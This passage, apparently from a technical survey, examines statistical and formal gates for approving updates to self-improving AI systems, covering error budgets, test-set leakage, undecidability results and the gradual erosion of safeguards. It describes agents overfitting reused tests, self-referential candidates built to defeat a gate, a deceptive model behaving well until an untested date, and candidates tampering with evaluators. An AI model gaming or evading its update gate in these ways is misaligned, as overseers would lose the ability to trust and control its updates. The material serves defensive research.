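An error budget limits the total instead. The developer fixes α, the chance of ever making a false acceptance that it can tolerate, and gives round n the allowance αₙ = 6α/(π²n²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the allowances add up to exactly α however long the agent runs. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the chances in each round, whether or not the errors are independent. With α = 5% and the same 1% limit, the zero-failure test becomes:

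| Round | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model with a 0.01% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 348 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.0304% | 806 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.000304% | 1,265 | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in rounds shrinks the allowance by a factor of 100, but the gate needs only about 458 more trials. Whether 1,265 trials are practical depends on how long each one takes.

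This schedule uses 61% of the budget in the first round and 94% in the first ten. A developer that knew there would be exactly 100 rounds could run fewer trials by dividing the budget equally, at 0.05% per round. Each round would then require 757 clean trials, or 75,700 in total, compared with about 107,000 under the declining schedule. The declining schedule is useful when nobody knows how many rounds the agent will run.

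### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A gate can check a ceiling on failures by counting them, but to decide whether version 41 is better than version 37, it has to compare the two. A small lead is weak evidence. If version 41 solved 412 tasks and version 37 solved 409, the three-task lead could come from 23 tasks that only version 41 solved and 20 that only version 37 solved. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 43 tasks would be like a coin toss, and 43 tosses give at least 23 heads about 38% of the time.

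Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, combine a paired comparison of this kind with an error budget. They keep the Gödel machine's idea that every change needs a justification, but accept statistical evidence where Schmidhuber demanded a proof. In their revised protocol, each update goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes changes and screens them on development data, which it can use as freely as it likes.
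2. The system freezes one candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It opens a numbered confirmation attempt and records the allowance αₖ before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on the confirmation tasks and installs the candidate only if the evidence passes the threshold for αₖ.
5. It records the result and continues from whichever version is now in place.

k counts every confirmation attempt, including failed and interrupted ones. Otherwise a crash or restart would restore the agent's budget. Screening on development data does not count toward k, because a good result there does not qualify a change for promotion.

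Wu and colleagues call the evidence in step 4 a certificate. It can be a coin-toss calculation like the one above, with the number of tasks fixed beforehand, or a betting test. In a betting test, the gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction of it, say half, on the candidate each time the two versions get different results. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected stake never grows, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate therefore accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%.

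Eight wins in a row are enough for that. The fixed-size test needs only five wins and no losses, since a fair coin lands heads five times in a row with probability 1/32. The betting test needs more wins, but the developer can check it after every task and stop as soon as the result is clear.

Given everything that happened before attempt k, a non-improving candidate passes with probability at most αₖ. Adding these bounds over all attempts proves that the chance of ever accepting such a candidate is at most the total budget. The bound holds even if the attempts depend on each other, so the agent may learn from past verdicts and propose any candidate. If the measure of quality also stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 95% every accepted version is better than the one it replaced.

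Most of the difficulty comes from the words "given everything that happened before", which require the test to remain valid for this particular candidate after the agent has seen all earlier results. The simplest way to ensure that is to draw new confirmation tasks after freezing the candidate. The system must also install exactly what it tested. If a developer tests one trained copy of version 41 and then retrains it with the same recipe, the certificate does not cover the new copy. Wu and colleagues also assume that the candidate cannot touch the evaluator or the record of the budget, and ensuring this is an engineering problem that no statistical test solves.

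### How it did in experiments

The results are less flattering to the error budget than one might expect. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let a system adjust a numerical integration method over 40 rounds and repeated this 2,000 times. When the system adopted any change that did well in a quick screen, 76.5% of the runs included at least one non-improving update. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, none did. The share of problems solved at the end rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, at about nine times the number of paired evaluations. However, an ordinary 5% test on each candidate, without any overall budget, also made no errors. It finished with a marginally higher score and cost slightly less. (No errors in 2,000 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%.)

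The ordinary test and the budget did differ in a second set of simulations. Between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs with the ordinary test contained a false acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with the budget. Both rates are far below 99.4% because a screen removed most of the worthless proposals and the test then wrongly accepted far fewer than 5% of the rest. But the budget also blocked useful changes. Where improvements were small, it accepted 0.32 of them per run, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary test, and final performance was about a quarter as high. Preventing false acceptances gained very little, because almost all of those the budget prevented were changes that made no difference.

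Small improvements are especially unlikely to pass in late rounds. For one such improvement, the chance of passing confirmation fell from 28.7% with the ordinary test to 4.6% at the tenth attempt under the budget. Wu and colleagues calculated that no test with the same error rate and the same 512 observations could have raised that chance above 14.6%. The developer has to collect more evidence, accept more risk or give up on small gains.

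They also tried the method on a real image classifier. The first candidate won on 3,941 confirmation draws and lost on 954, so the system installed it. The second had looked 0.43 percentage points better on development data but won 401 draws and lost 405, so the system kept the incumbent. The trial shows that the procedure runs, but the ordinary test would also have rejected the second candidate, and two decisions are too few to show how often the gate errs. Wu and colleagues now call the longer learning runs from 2025 exploratory, because in some of them the plotted bounds do not support the acceptances the team had reported.

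I think whether an error budget is worth using depends on how much harm a false acceptance would do. If it would only let through a harmless change to a numerical method, the budget isn't worth the improvements lost. But losing a few improvements is reasonable when a false acceptance would let a deceptive model start writing its successor's training data.

### What it gives up against a proof

The statistical certificate covers only the average score on a stated set of tasks, while the Gödel machine's proof also accounts for the option of waiting. A candidate could score better on average while its rare failures become much worse, and Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses.

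The system also can't change the verifier, whereas Schmidhuber's can change its proof searcher. Any change to the verifier requires a separate argument. The bound doesn't guarantee progress either. Wu and colleagues show that if each attempt can draw on only a limited amount of evidence then, under some further conditions, the gate will accept only finitely many updates however long it runs.

### What a reused test set gives away

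New confirmation tasks are expensive, so most self-improving systems test every candidate on the same ones, and the agent gradually learns what is on the test. In an extreme case, the test has 500 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the gate reports the score after every round. An agent can change one answer at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and reach full marks after about 500 rounds, having learned only the answers to those questions.

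A real agent leaks information about the test tasks into its proposals more slowly, and can do so without intending to. It learns from each acceptance that a change suited these particular tasks. It then builds on all the accepted changes, including those that happened to fit these tasks but don't help in general. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that an ordinary correction for repeated testing does not fix this. The correction assumes that each candidate is independent of the test data, but here earlier results on that data helped produce the candidate.

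Drawing new tasks after freezing the candidate solves the problem completely, because earlier verdicts give no information about those tasks. But the declining schedule used about 107,000 tasks over 100 rounds, and someone has to write and check them all. Wu and colleagues reduce this work for their image classifier by drawing a new random sample from the same pool of about 50,000 images at each attempt. The test remains valid, but only for performance on that pool. If the agent gradually adapts to those images, the gate will correctly certify improvement on them, but that improvement may not extend to other images.

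Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring do not necessarily limit errors over many rounds of proposals. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the betting test to each candidate separately, which lets the gate watch results as they arrive and stop early without raising its error rate. The theorem does not cover an agent that uses past verdicts to design its next proposal for the same tasks, and ZayxShawn treats that case as something to check by experiment. The 5% limit also applies to each candidate rather than the whole run, so it still permits five false acceptances per 100 worthless proposals.

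In practice PACE did much better than its bound. A separate language model proposed changes to the instructions of small models that solved school mathematics problems, and the gate had only 40 problems to test each change on. When there was one large improvement to find, a gate that accepted every change with a higher score accepted three or more changes per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When there was no improvement to find, the simple gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. ZayxShawn also tried a correction across rounds but dropped it because it missed the real improvement at a strict setting.

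The third option is to limit what the agent learns. In REUSE, Sun and colleagues' method, the agent is told only which candidate the gate promoted, if any, and never sees scores or results on individual tasks. These verdicts still reveal a little about the test data, but the developer can count how much. Once the agent's starting point and random choices are fixed, each possible sequence of past verdicts determines the next set of candidates, which depend on the test data only through those verdicts. The developer can therefore treat the problem as a very long list of ordinary tests and divide the error budget among all of them, including those that are never run.

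With one candidate per round and p promotions so far, the number of possible histories at round t is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. At round 100, after five promotions, that is about 71.5 million. Even when the allowance is divided by a number this large, the evidence needed grows only with the number's logarithm.

For example, under the zero-failure rule, 100 rounds of accepting or refusing one candidate have fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ possible decision points. Splitting 5% evenly among them requires ln(2¹⁰⁰/0.05) / −ln 0.99, or 7,195, clean tasks. One sealed set of that size could serve for all 100 rounds, in place of tens of thousands of fresh tasks. However, a good model with a 0.01% failure rate would pass all 7,195 tasks only 49% of the time, so a practical version would need to allow a few failures and use a larger set. The guarantee also disappears if an engineer pastes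 a list of failed tasks into a channel that the agent can read.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task in which a language model adjusted a program that classifies forest types. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round. They used 50,000 further examples to judge whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table gives the total number of false promotions over 30 runs and the average final improvement per run:

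| Gate | False promotions, 2,000 test examples | Final improvement (points) | False promotions, 10,000 test examples | Final improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest measured score | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| 5% test per candidate, similar to PACE | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 5% split evenly over all comparisons | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions and lost no performance. But the even split also made none, even though it ignores the leak, so the experiment does not show that correcting for the leak was necessary. REUSE probably did better than the even split because it uses more of its budget early, when large improvements are easiest to find. In the first round, its allowance per comparison is 50 times the even split's. The crudest gate performed as well as REUSE despite making 75 false promotions. Those promotions did little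 lasting damage on this task, but we can't assume the same for a model that trains its successor.

Most gates should probably use a mixture of data. The agent can use development data without limit, a sealed set that returns only verdicts can be used to decide routine promotions, and the developer can save fresh tasks for the step into internal deployment, where a false acceptance would do the most harm. A betting test can reduce the amount of testing needed for any of these.

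### Looking beyond the average score

Several gates from 2026 check for problems that a comparison of averages misses. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looks at the tasks that a candidate breaks. In the example with 23 wins and 20 losses, version 41 has a higher score but fails 20 tasks that version 37 could do, and the higher average does not help users who relied on those tasks.

SAGE counts each broken task as λ losses, where λ is at least 1. A candidate with w wins and ℓ broken tasks must have w > λℓ. It must also pass a coin-toss test in which the coin lands heads with probability λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 2, the coin lands heads two times in three, and a candidate with no losses needs eight wins to pass at the 5% level, instead of the five needed with a fair coin. SAGE also caps the share of previously solved tasks that a candidate may break. A large enough gain can outweigh the penalty,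 but no gain lets a candidate exceed the cap, so the cap is a hard criterion in the sense of the previous section.

Wang and colleagues tested this on agents that edit their own written instructions, using five benchmarks and four language models. SAGE reduced the share of broken tasks in 19 of the 20 combinations, in one case from 42.8% to zero, and final scores were 8.7 points higher on average. SAGE does not control errors over a whole run, and it reuses its validation tasks. A tight cap also needs care when outputs vary. If version 37 solves each task 90% of the time, an identical copy will seem to break about a tenth of the tasks version 37 solved.

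*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control code around a fixed model. To keep the agent from fitting the test, a critic reads each proposed change before any evaluation and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark.

RRSI also measures noise directly, by running the unchanged harness several times to see how much its score varies. A candidate may then score below the best so far by no more than that amount. Comparing with the best score rather than the latest prevents a series of small declines from adding up. Other rules limit the number of edits per proposal, more tightly in later rounds, and require larger gains from changes that make the agent more expensive to run.

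The results are the clearest evidence here that a reused test can mislead, because a gate based only on the reused legal tasks would have chosen the system with the lower average on three other benchmarks. Without these restrictions, the score on the legal tasks rose from 89.4 to 92.8, while the average on the other benchmarks rose only from 39.7 to 40.3. With RRSI, the legal score reached only 90.5, but the other average rose to 43.6.

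RRSI offers no bound on the probability of error, so it cannot replace a statistical test. Its critic and proposer were also the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the critic may have missed the same errors as the proposer. RRSI would still be a sensible filter to use before a test with an error budget.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

All the budgets so far limit the chance of even one false acceptance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. If the limit is 5% and the gate accepts 100 updates, about five may be bad.

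TRUST lets the gate become more lenient as it accepts more updates. In each round, it deducts αₜ/(R + 1) from the budget, where αₜ is the error rate allowed in that round and R is the number of updates accepted so far. After nine acceptances, the same deduction allows an error rate ten times as high as it did with none. A language model may also direct more of the budget to proposals that look promising. It can move the budget between rounds but cannot increase the total, so poor judgement wastes opportunities but does not break the guarantee.

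On average over three benchmarks and two models, TRUST reduced the share of accepted updates that made the system worse from 45.6% to 2.8%, and its final scores were higher than those of the other statistical gates tested. However, its guarantee assumes that reusing data inflates a candidate's results by no more than a limit the developer chooses. If the true inflation is larger, the guarantee no longer holds.

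A limit on the share seems right for ordinary performance, where the next good update can make up for a bad one, but it is wrong for something like stealing credentials, where one bad version may be enough to cause serious harm.

TRUST also lets the developer ignore losses smaller than a chosen tolerance, which makes useful updates easier to accept. But with a tolerance of one percentage point, twenty accepted updates that each lose 0.9 points would lower the score by 18 points, and none would count as bad. A gate with such a tolerance therefore also needs a fixed minimum score or a comparison with the best version so far, as in RRSI.

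## What no automatic gate can certify

A statistical gate can limit how often version 41 fails on tasks like those in its test. Developers would like a stronger gate that reads the candidate's code and weights and works out whether it will ever misbehave, in any situation. No such gate can always finish, always be right and handle every possible candidate. The core of the proof dates from 1936. Useful gates are still possible, and the details of the proof show which ones.

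### From the halting problem to the gate

Alan Turing's halting problem is to determine, for any program, whether it will finish or run forever. No checker can do this correctly and in finite time for every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

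For any program M, we can build a candidate that runs M privately, does something forbidden if M finishes, and otherwise does nothing. This candidate is safe exactly when M runs forever. A gate that always finished and always judged such candidates correctly could therefore be used to decide, for every M, whether M finishes, which no program can do.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes this candidate as a plan to solve a puzzle and then open a safe. The puzzle could be Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe at the first exception. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture either, so a gate that certified this program would have settled a famous open problem. When Pérez-Acle tested the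 program for up to a million steps, it passed every time. At step 1,001, the same test caught a control program built on the false claim that every square is below one million.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, describe a system that runs another program internally and switches to a different goal if that program finishes. No algorithm can decide for every system of this kind whether it will keep its goal forever, so they conclude that checks have to continue while a system is in use.

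### A candidate built from the gate

Moser and colleagues construct a candidate that defeats a particular gate. They use a very simple measure of quality: J(p) is 1 if program p finishes on a fixed input and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent p outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The candidate q contains a copy of the gate V, runs it on the pair (p, q), and then does one of two things:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than the incumbent, so the gate has made a false acceptance.
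- If V refuses q, then q outputs 1. It is better than the incumbent, so the gate has made a false rejection.

The program q can refer to its own code because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The argument also works for much richer measures of quality, as long as the measure depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and ranks some achievable behaviour above another.

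Several obvious repairs fail. A gate that uses coin flips and is wrong at most a third of the time cannot exist either, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer can gradually learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one doesn't help either. Moser and colleagues build a proposal generator that defeats any such search, even one that can read the generator's code.

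The theorem covers only automatic procedures, so it does not apply to a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on human judgement. That is sensible, but a person cannot settle Goldbach's conjecture by reading the program either. People help mainly by supplying information that the gate lacks or by deciding that a candidate is not worth the risk.

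### What evidence can establish

A developer might try to avoid the problem with two lists of rules, one for recognising acceptable programs and one for recognising forbidden ones. Pérez-Acle requires every verdict to come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time, and considers three requirements for a program: never perform a forbidden action, never let the output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually.

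A recording of a forbidden action proves that the ban was violated, but no recording of good behaviour proves that the next step will be good too. For the other two rules, even violations can't always be proved. If a program has published something for one value of the secret and nothing for the other, it may have leaked the secret, or the second run may just be slower. A customer who has waited a year for an answer might still get one tomorrow, so the wait doesn't prove a violation.

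Some harmless programs can be proven harmless, so a list of acceptable programs can be long and useful, but it can't be complete. Pérez-Acle shows how to write a harmless program that any given list misses. The program searches for evidence that it is on the list, and opens the safe if it finds some. If the list contains only harmless programs, it can't include this one, so the program searches forever and harms nobody. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the list's evidence.

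### Three demands, and how to drop one

The theorems rule out an automatic gate that is never wrong, never over-cautious and able to judge all programs, but a developer can build one with any two of these properties.

A conservative gate, such as the Gödel machine's requirement of a proof for every change, does not accept every good update. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many of them. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, already works in roughly this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe.

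Other gates judge only some programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends AI designs that always halt, because a gate can in principle decide how they will behave, though they may still behave badly. A language model always halts because it takes a fixed number of operations to produce its next word, but an agent that uses the model to write and run arbitrary code may not.

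A time limit also helps. Suppose a program's score counts only what it does in its first T steps, and the proposer may submit at most B candidates. The gate can then run them all for T steps and pick one that scores better than the incumbent. The self-referring candidate can no longer defeat the gate. Running B candidates for T steps each takes more than T steps, so a candidate that ran the whole gate internally would run out of time and score zero. The gate's guarantee holds only within these limits, and other designs have similar restrictions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) judges changes only within a finite simulation, and *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves its acceptance rules by listing every case within a bounded scope.

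### The objection that real machines are finite

Every real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable in principle for programs that run on one without outside input. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, and if it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. A gate could therefore run the candidate for 2ᵐ steps and check whether it halts.

Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. For any gate, there is a program of roughly m bits that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate predicts, and a gate that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps to judge it. For 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. With a time limit of T steps, the gate needs on the order of T steps. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly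 concludes that a program can in principle always decide whether a fixed finite system is safe, but that in the worst case this takes an infeasible amount of computing.

Pérez-Acle also tested this with eight gates and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gate that ran each program for the full time was always right. All the others, including one that ran programs for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, failed every time against programs written to defeat them.

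So finiteness doesn't give us a perfect gate. A better objection is that programs like these may be very rare. Pérez-Acle found that only 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and that most of those misbehaved early. For the longest programs, with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length.

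Random programs are a poor model of what a research agent submits, because the agent's proposals have survived a selection process that rewards passing the gate. They probably lie somewhere between random and adversarial. A deceptive model could also defeat the gate without any number theory, by behaving well until a date that the tests neither reach nor simulate. The theorems are a poor guide to how often a gate will fail in practice, but they are a good reason to disbelieve any claim that an automatic gate works on everything.

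### Bounded risk and unlimited improvement

Suppose the developer accepts that the gate will sometimes be wrong. Can it keep the total risk low over an endless series of rounds and still let improvements through? Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this into two conditions. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe candidate in round n, and tₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Then:

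- Σ δₙ must be finite. The expected number of false acceptances is then finite, and there is some chance that the gate never makes one.
- Σ tₙ must be infinite. Otherwise, the gate would eventually stop accepting anything, even if every proposal were good.

These conditions conflict when safe and unsafe candidates produce similar results on the gate's tests. Suppose the gate's only input is one score per candidate. The scores follow a bell curve in both groups, but safe candidates score one standard deviation higher on average. A gate that admits 1% of the unsafe candidates can admit at most 9.2% of the safe ones. If it admits only 0.01% of the unsafe candidates, it can admit at most 0.33% of the safe ones.

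More generally, Scrivens shows that tₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where β is between 0 and 1, and C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap. If δₙ falls like 1/nᵖ with p above 1, then tₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^(pβ), apart from a constant factor, so the sum of the tₙ is finite whenever pβ is above 1. The theorem assumes that the groups overlap enough to choose a β with pβ above 1, which is always possible for the two bell curves, and that the overlap is the same in every round. Under these assumptions, a gate whose risk falls at such a rate will eventually stop accepting improvements.

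Scrivens acknowledges a gap in the theorem. If δₙ falls more slowly, like 1/(n ln² n), its sum is still finite, but the best possible gate may satisfy both conditions. Scrivens therefore adds a limit for any fixed number of rounds N. If the false-acceptance chances add up to B and the two bell curves are Δ standard deviations apart, then the acceptance chances for safe candidates add up to at most N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If every proposal is good, this is the largest possible expected number of improvements the gate accepts.

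The error-budget gate from the last section, which ran more trials in each round, does far better than this limit. Its false-acceptance chances add up to 5%, so it meets the first condition. A model with a 0.01% failure rate passes round n with a probability of about 0.97·n^(−0.02). That falls so slowly that the sum is infinite, so the gate meets the second condition too. The table compares the two, assuming that every proposal is good:

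| Rounds | Most acceptances with fixed evidence (Δ = 1, B = 1) | Expected acceptances with a growing sample (total risk 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 33 | about 8,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | about 750,000 |

This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a constant overlap and the growing sample changes it. The gate runs 3,097 trials in the millionth round, about nine times as many as in the first, so good and bad models become easier to tell apart. Scrivens also has a version of the theorem for changing distributions, but it requires the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much the distributions differ, to stay below a fixed bound. When trials are independent, that divergence grows in proportion to their number.

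The improvement takes about 2.9 billion trials over a million rounds. It also depends on good models failing clearly less often than the limit allows. With a 1% limit, a model that fails 0.6% of the time would pass in round n with a probability that falls like n^(−1.2), and the gate would eventually stop accepting such models. Allowing a few failures and running more trials would fix this. But no number of trials would catch a fault that never appears in testing, such as one that starts on a certain date.

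### The proposed escape through verification

Scrivens concludes that gates should verify candidates instead of classifying them. The proposed verifier needs a model that the developer has already shown to be safe by some margin m, and a bound L on how much the model's behaviour can change per unit of change in its parameters. The gate accepts any candidate whose parameters are less than m/L away from the original's. No such candidate can use up the whole margin, so the gate never accepts an unsafe model, and it still accepts some updates.

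The ball is also a rule for sorting candidates into two groups, so the contrast between verifying and classifying is somewhat misleading. The theorem does not apply to the ball because no unsafe candidate lies inside it, so the two groups do not overlap there. As with the growing sample, the difference comes from better evidence.

Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. By the arithmetic of the last section, 50 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5.8%. The guarantee also depends on L, and Scrivens did not prove its value but estimated it from 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five for safety.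 The formula would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, so the test shows little about whether the formula puts the boundary in the right place.

The balls are tiny when they are calculated from mathematically proved values of L. Scrivens calculates that for a model with Qwen-7B's architecture and about seven billion parameters, the ball has room for about two training steps. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), extends the experiments to a model of that size by checking it layer by layer. But a limit on perplexity is far weaker than a guarantee against deception, and nobody has a comparable margin to measure for deception.

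### Why capacity has to stay bounded

A gate also depends on its test results carrying over to new data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when this still holds for an agent that can change what kind of predictor it is.

One example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can match any labelling of d + 1 points. If the agent has 1,000 examples and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can reach degree 999 and fit them all perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on those examples is therefore no evidence that the agent will classify the next one correctly.

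The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, or capacity, which is the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can fit under every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues call a family learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to its best predictor with high probability, whatever the data look like. They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if *all the predictors it could ever reach*, taken together, have bounded capacity.

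"Taken together" matters because a gate that checks only the capacity of each new version can miss the problem. A family with a single predictor has a capacity of zero, but an agent that can move through infinitely many such families may be able to fit anything. Adding layers, tools or memory may increase capacity, but switching to a different training algorithm within the same family doesn't.

### The two-gate rule, with numbers

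Wang and colleagues propose a two-part rule. Before looking at the validation data, the developer fixes a family of predictors with capacity at most K, and the gate rejects any change that leads outside it. The gate also requires the error rate on the validation data to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any predictor in the family, and τ is the real improvement the developer wants.

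The rule doubles ε because both measurements can be wrong. The incumbent may be better than its score by ε, and the candidate may be worse by ε. If the measured improvement is at least 2ε + τ, the true improvement is at least τ.

Apart from a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Take the constant as 1, δ as 5% and τ as one percentage point. The gate then needs these improvements in measured error:

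| Capacity limit K | 10,000 validation examples | 1,000,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 64 points | 7.3 points |

Suppose the incumbent has a measured error of 30%, K is 10 and there are 10,000 examples. A candidate with a measured error of 25% fails, though it may well be better, and one at 21% passes. The gate can accept at most three changes in total, because a fourth would require a measured error below zero. With K at 1,000 and the same data, the gate can never accept a change.

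In return, the developer can use the same validation data for every decision, because ε covers the whole family at once. The agent may adapt freely to past verdicts within that family. But the data must be independent samples from a fixed distribution, and nobody may adjust the family or the thresholds after seeing the results. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate.

The rule as it stands is useless for a whole language model. A neural network's capacity is usually at least as large as its number of parameters, so for a billion parameters and an ε of one point, the formula requires about ten trillion validation examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks generalise much better than this worst case suggests, but a developer who relies on that has empirical evidence, not a guarantee.

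The rule is more practical when the agent can choose only from a fixed menu. If the menu allows at most a million predictors, a standard bound for finite families gives an ε of about 3.0 percentage points with 10,000 examples. With a thousand predictors, ε would be 2.3 points. A menu can therefore be fairly long without requiring much more data.

### Restrictions that make a gate possible

The most useful restriction is on the kinds of change an agent may propose. Pérez-Acle points out that a gate only needs a checkable list that includes every program the developer has to accept and none that is forbidden. The list may include or exclude any other program. For the coding model, the developer might let the research agent choose the learning rate, the batch size and the mix of approved datasets from fixed menus, but not edit the training code. A simple script can check whether a proposal fits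 these limits, but the resulting model still has to go through the statistical tests because the script can't check how the model will behave.

Crude lists can reject many good candidates. On small artificial systems, Pérez-Acle's simplest safety rule accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A developer can reject fewer of them by writing rules that evidence can confirm. For example, a finite record can confirm "The agent obtains a signed approval before its first write to the database," but not "The agent never writes to the database without permission," which covers everything the agent will ever do. For later writes, the developer can put a control in the database itself that blocks any write without an approval.

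The developer should also set a limit on the total capacity of the family of systems the agent can reach, and raise it only when there is enough new data to support a larger family. Separate limits on model size, tools and memory aren't enough unless they also limit the combined capacity.

The gate has to reject any candidate it can't prove safe. A search for a proof may never end, so the gate needs a deadline, and reaching the deadline must count as a failure to prove safety. If developers respond to these rejections by letting unproved candidates through, the gate loses its guarantee against false acceptances.

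## How a gate loses its value as changes accumulate

A gate can also weaken while everyone follows its rules. It compares each candidate with the current system, so a loss too small or too well hidden to affect any single comparison can build up over fifty of them. Tests also become less useful over time, and reusing a test set gradually leaks its contents. OpenAI ran into a similar problem within a single run, when a model working over a long period took steps that looked acceptable individually.

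### Two safeguards against one fault

Suppose the harness around version 37 has two safeguards against leaking passwords: a written rule never to repeat a password, and a filter that blocks outgoing messages containing one. Some tasks are traps that tempt the model to leak a password, and with neither safeguard it would do so in half of them. Each safeguard alone stops 98% of those leaks, and the two fail independently.

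The gate runs 40 tasks, including four traps. It accepts a candidate if it solves more tasks than the incumbent and leaks nothing. Version 38 drops the filter, which sometimes blocked harmless messages, so it solves a few more tasks. Version 39 keeps the same harness but uses a cheaper model that ignores the written rule.

| Version | Working safeguards | Leaks per 100 traps | Chance that four traps reveal a leak |
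|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Rule and filter | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 38 | Rule | 1 | 4% |
| 39 | None | 50 | 94% |
| 39, if version 38 had kept the filter | Filter | 1 | 4% |

The gate will probably accept version 38. A larger test would not help much, because version 38 is safe, with a leak rate of 1% against a ceiling of, say, 5%. The leaks become a problem in version 39, when the developer swaps in a new model. If the traps reveal them, the developer will blame the new model, which would have been fine with the filter in place. If the developer doesn't run the gate again after the swap, users will find the leaks first.

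The gate could have caught the loss at version 38 if it had included a test with the written rule switched off. Without the rule, version 37 still has its filter and leaks in 1% of traps, while version 38 leaks in half of them. Thirty traps are easily enough to detect that difference.

### How the gates handled deletions

Liu and Long (2026) tested this in *Masked Erosion* on agents that improve their own harnesses. They call a deletion masked if the system is safe both before and after it. Such a deletion reduces the *margin*, the smallest number of safeguards that must be removed before harm occurs in more than 5% of traps. The margin falls from two in version 37 to one in version 38.

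The experiments used two simulated environments, each with four written safeguards. In AppWorld, the agent keeps notes of login details, and a trap contains another user's working password. The safeguards are a label on each note naming its owner, and instructions to check a password against the requester's own, confirm the account after logging in, and never act for anyone else. In OpsSim, a careless clean-up deletes entries that are still in use.

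In each environment, So and colleagues first measured the harm under all 16 combinations of safeguards. They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. The loops usually had eight rounds of 40 tasks, and about four tasks in each round were traps. In 393 of the loops, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, to test whether the gate would allow the deletion.

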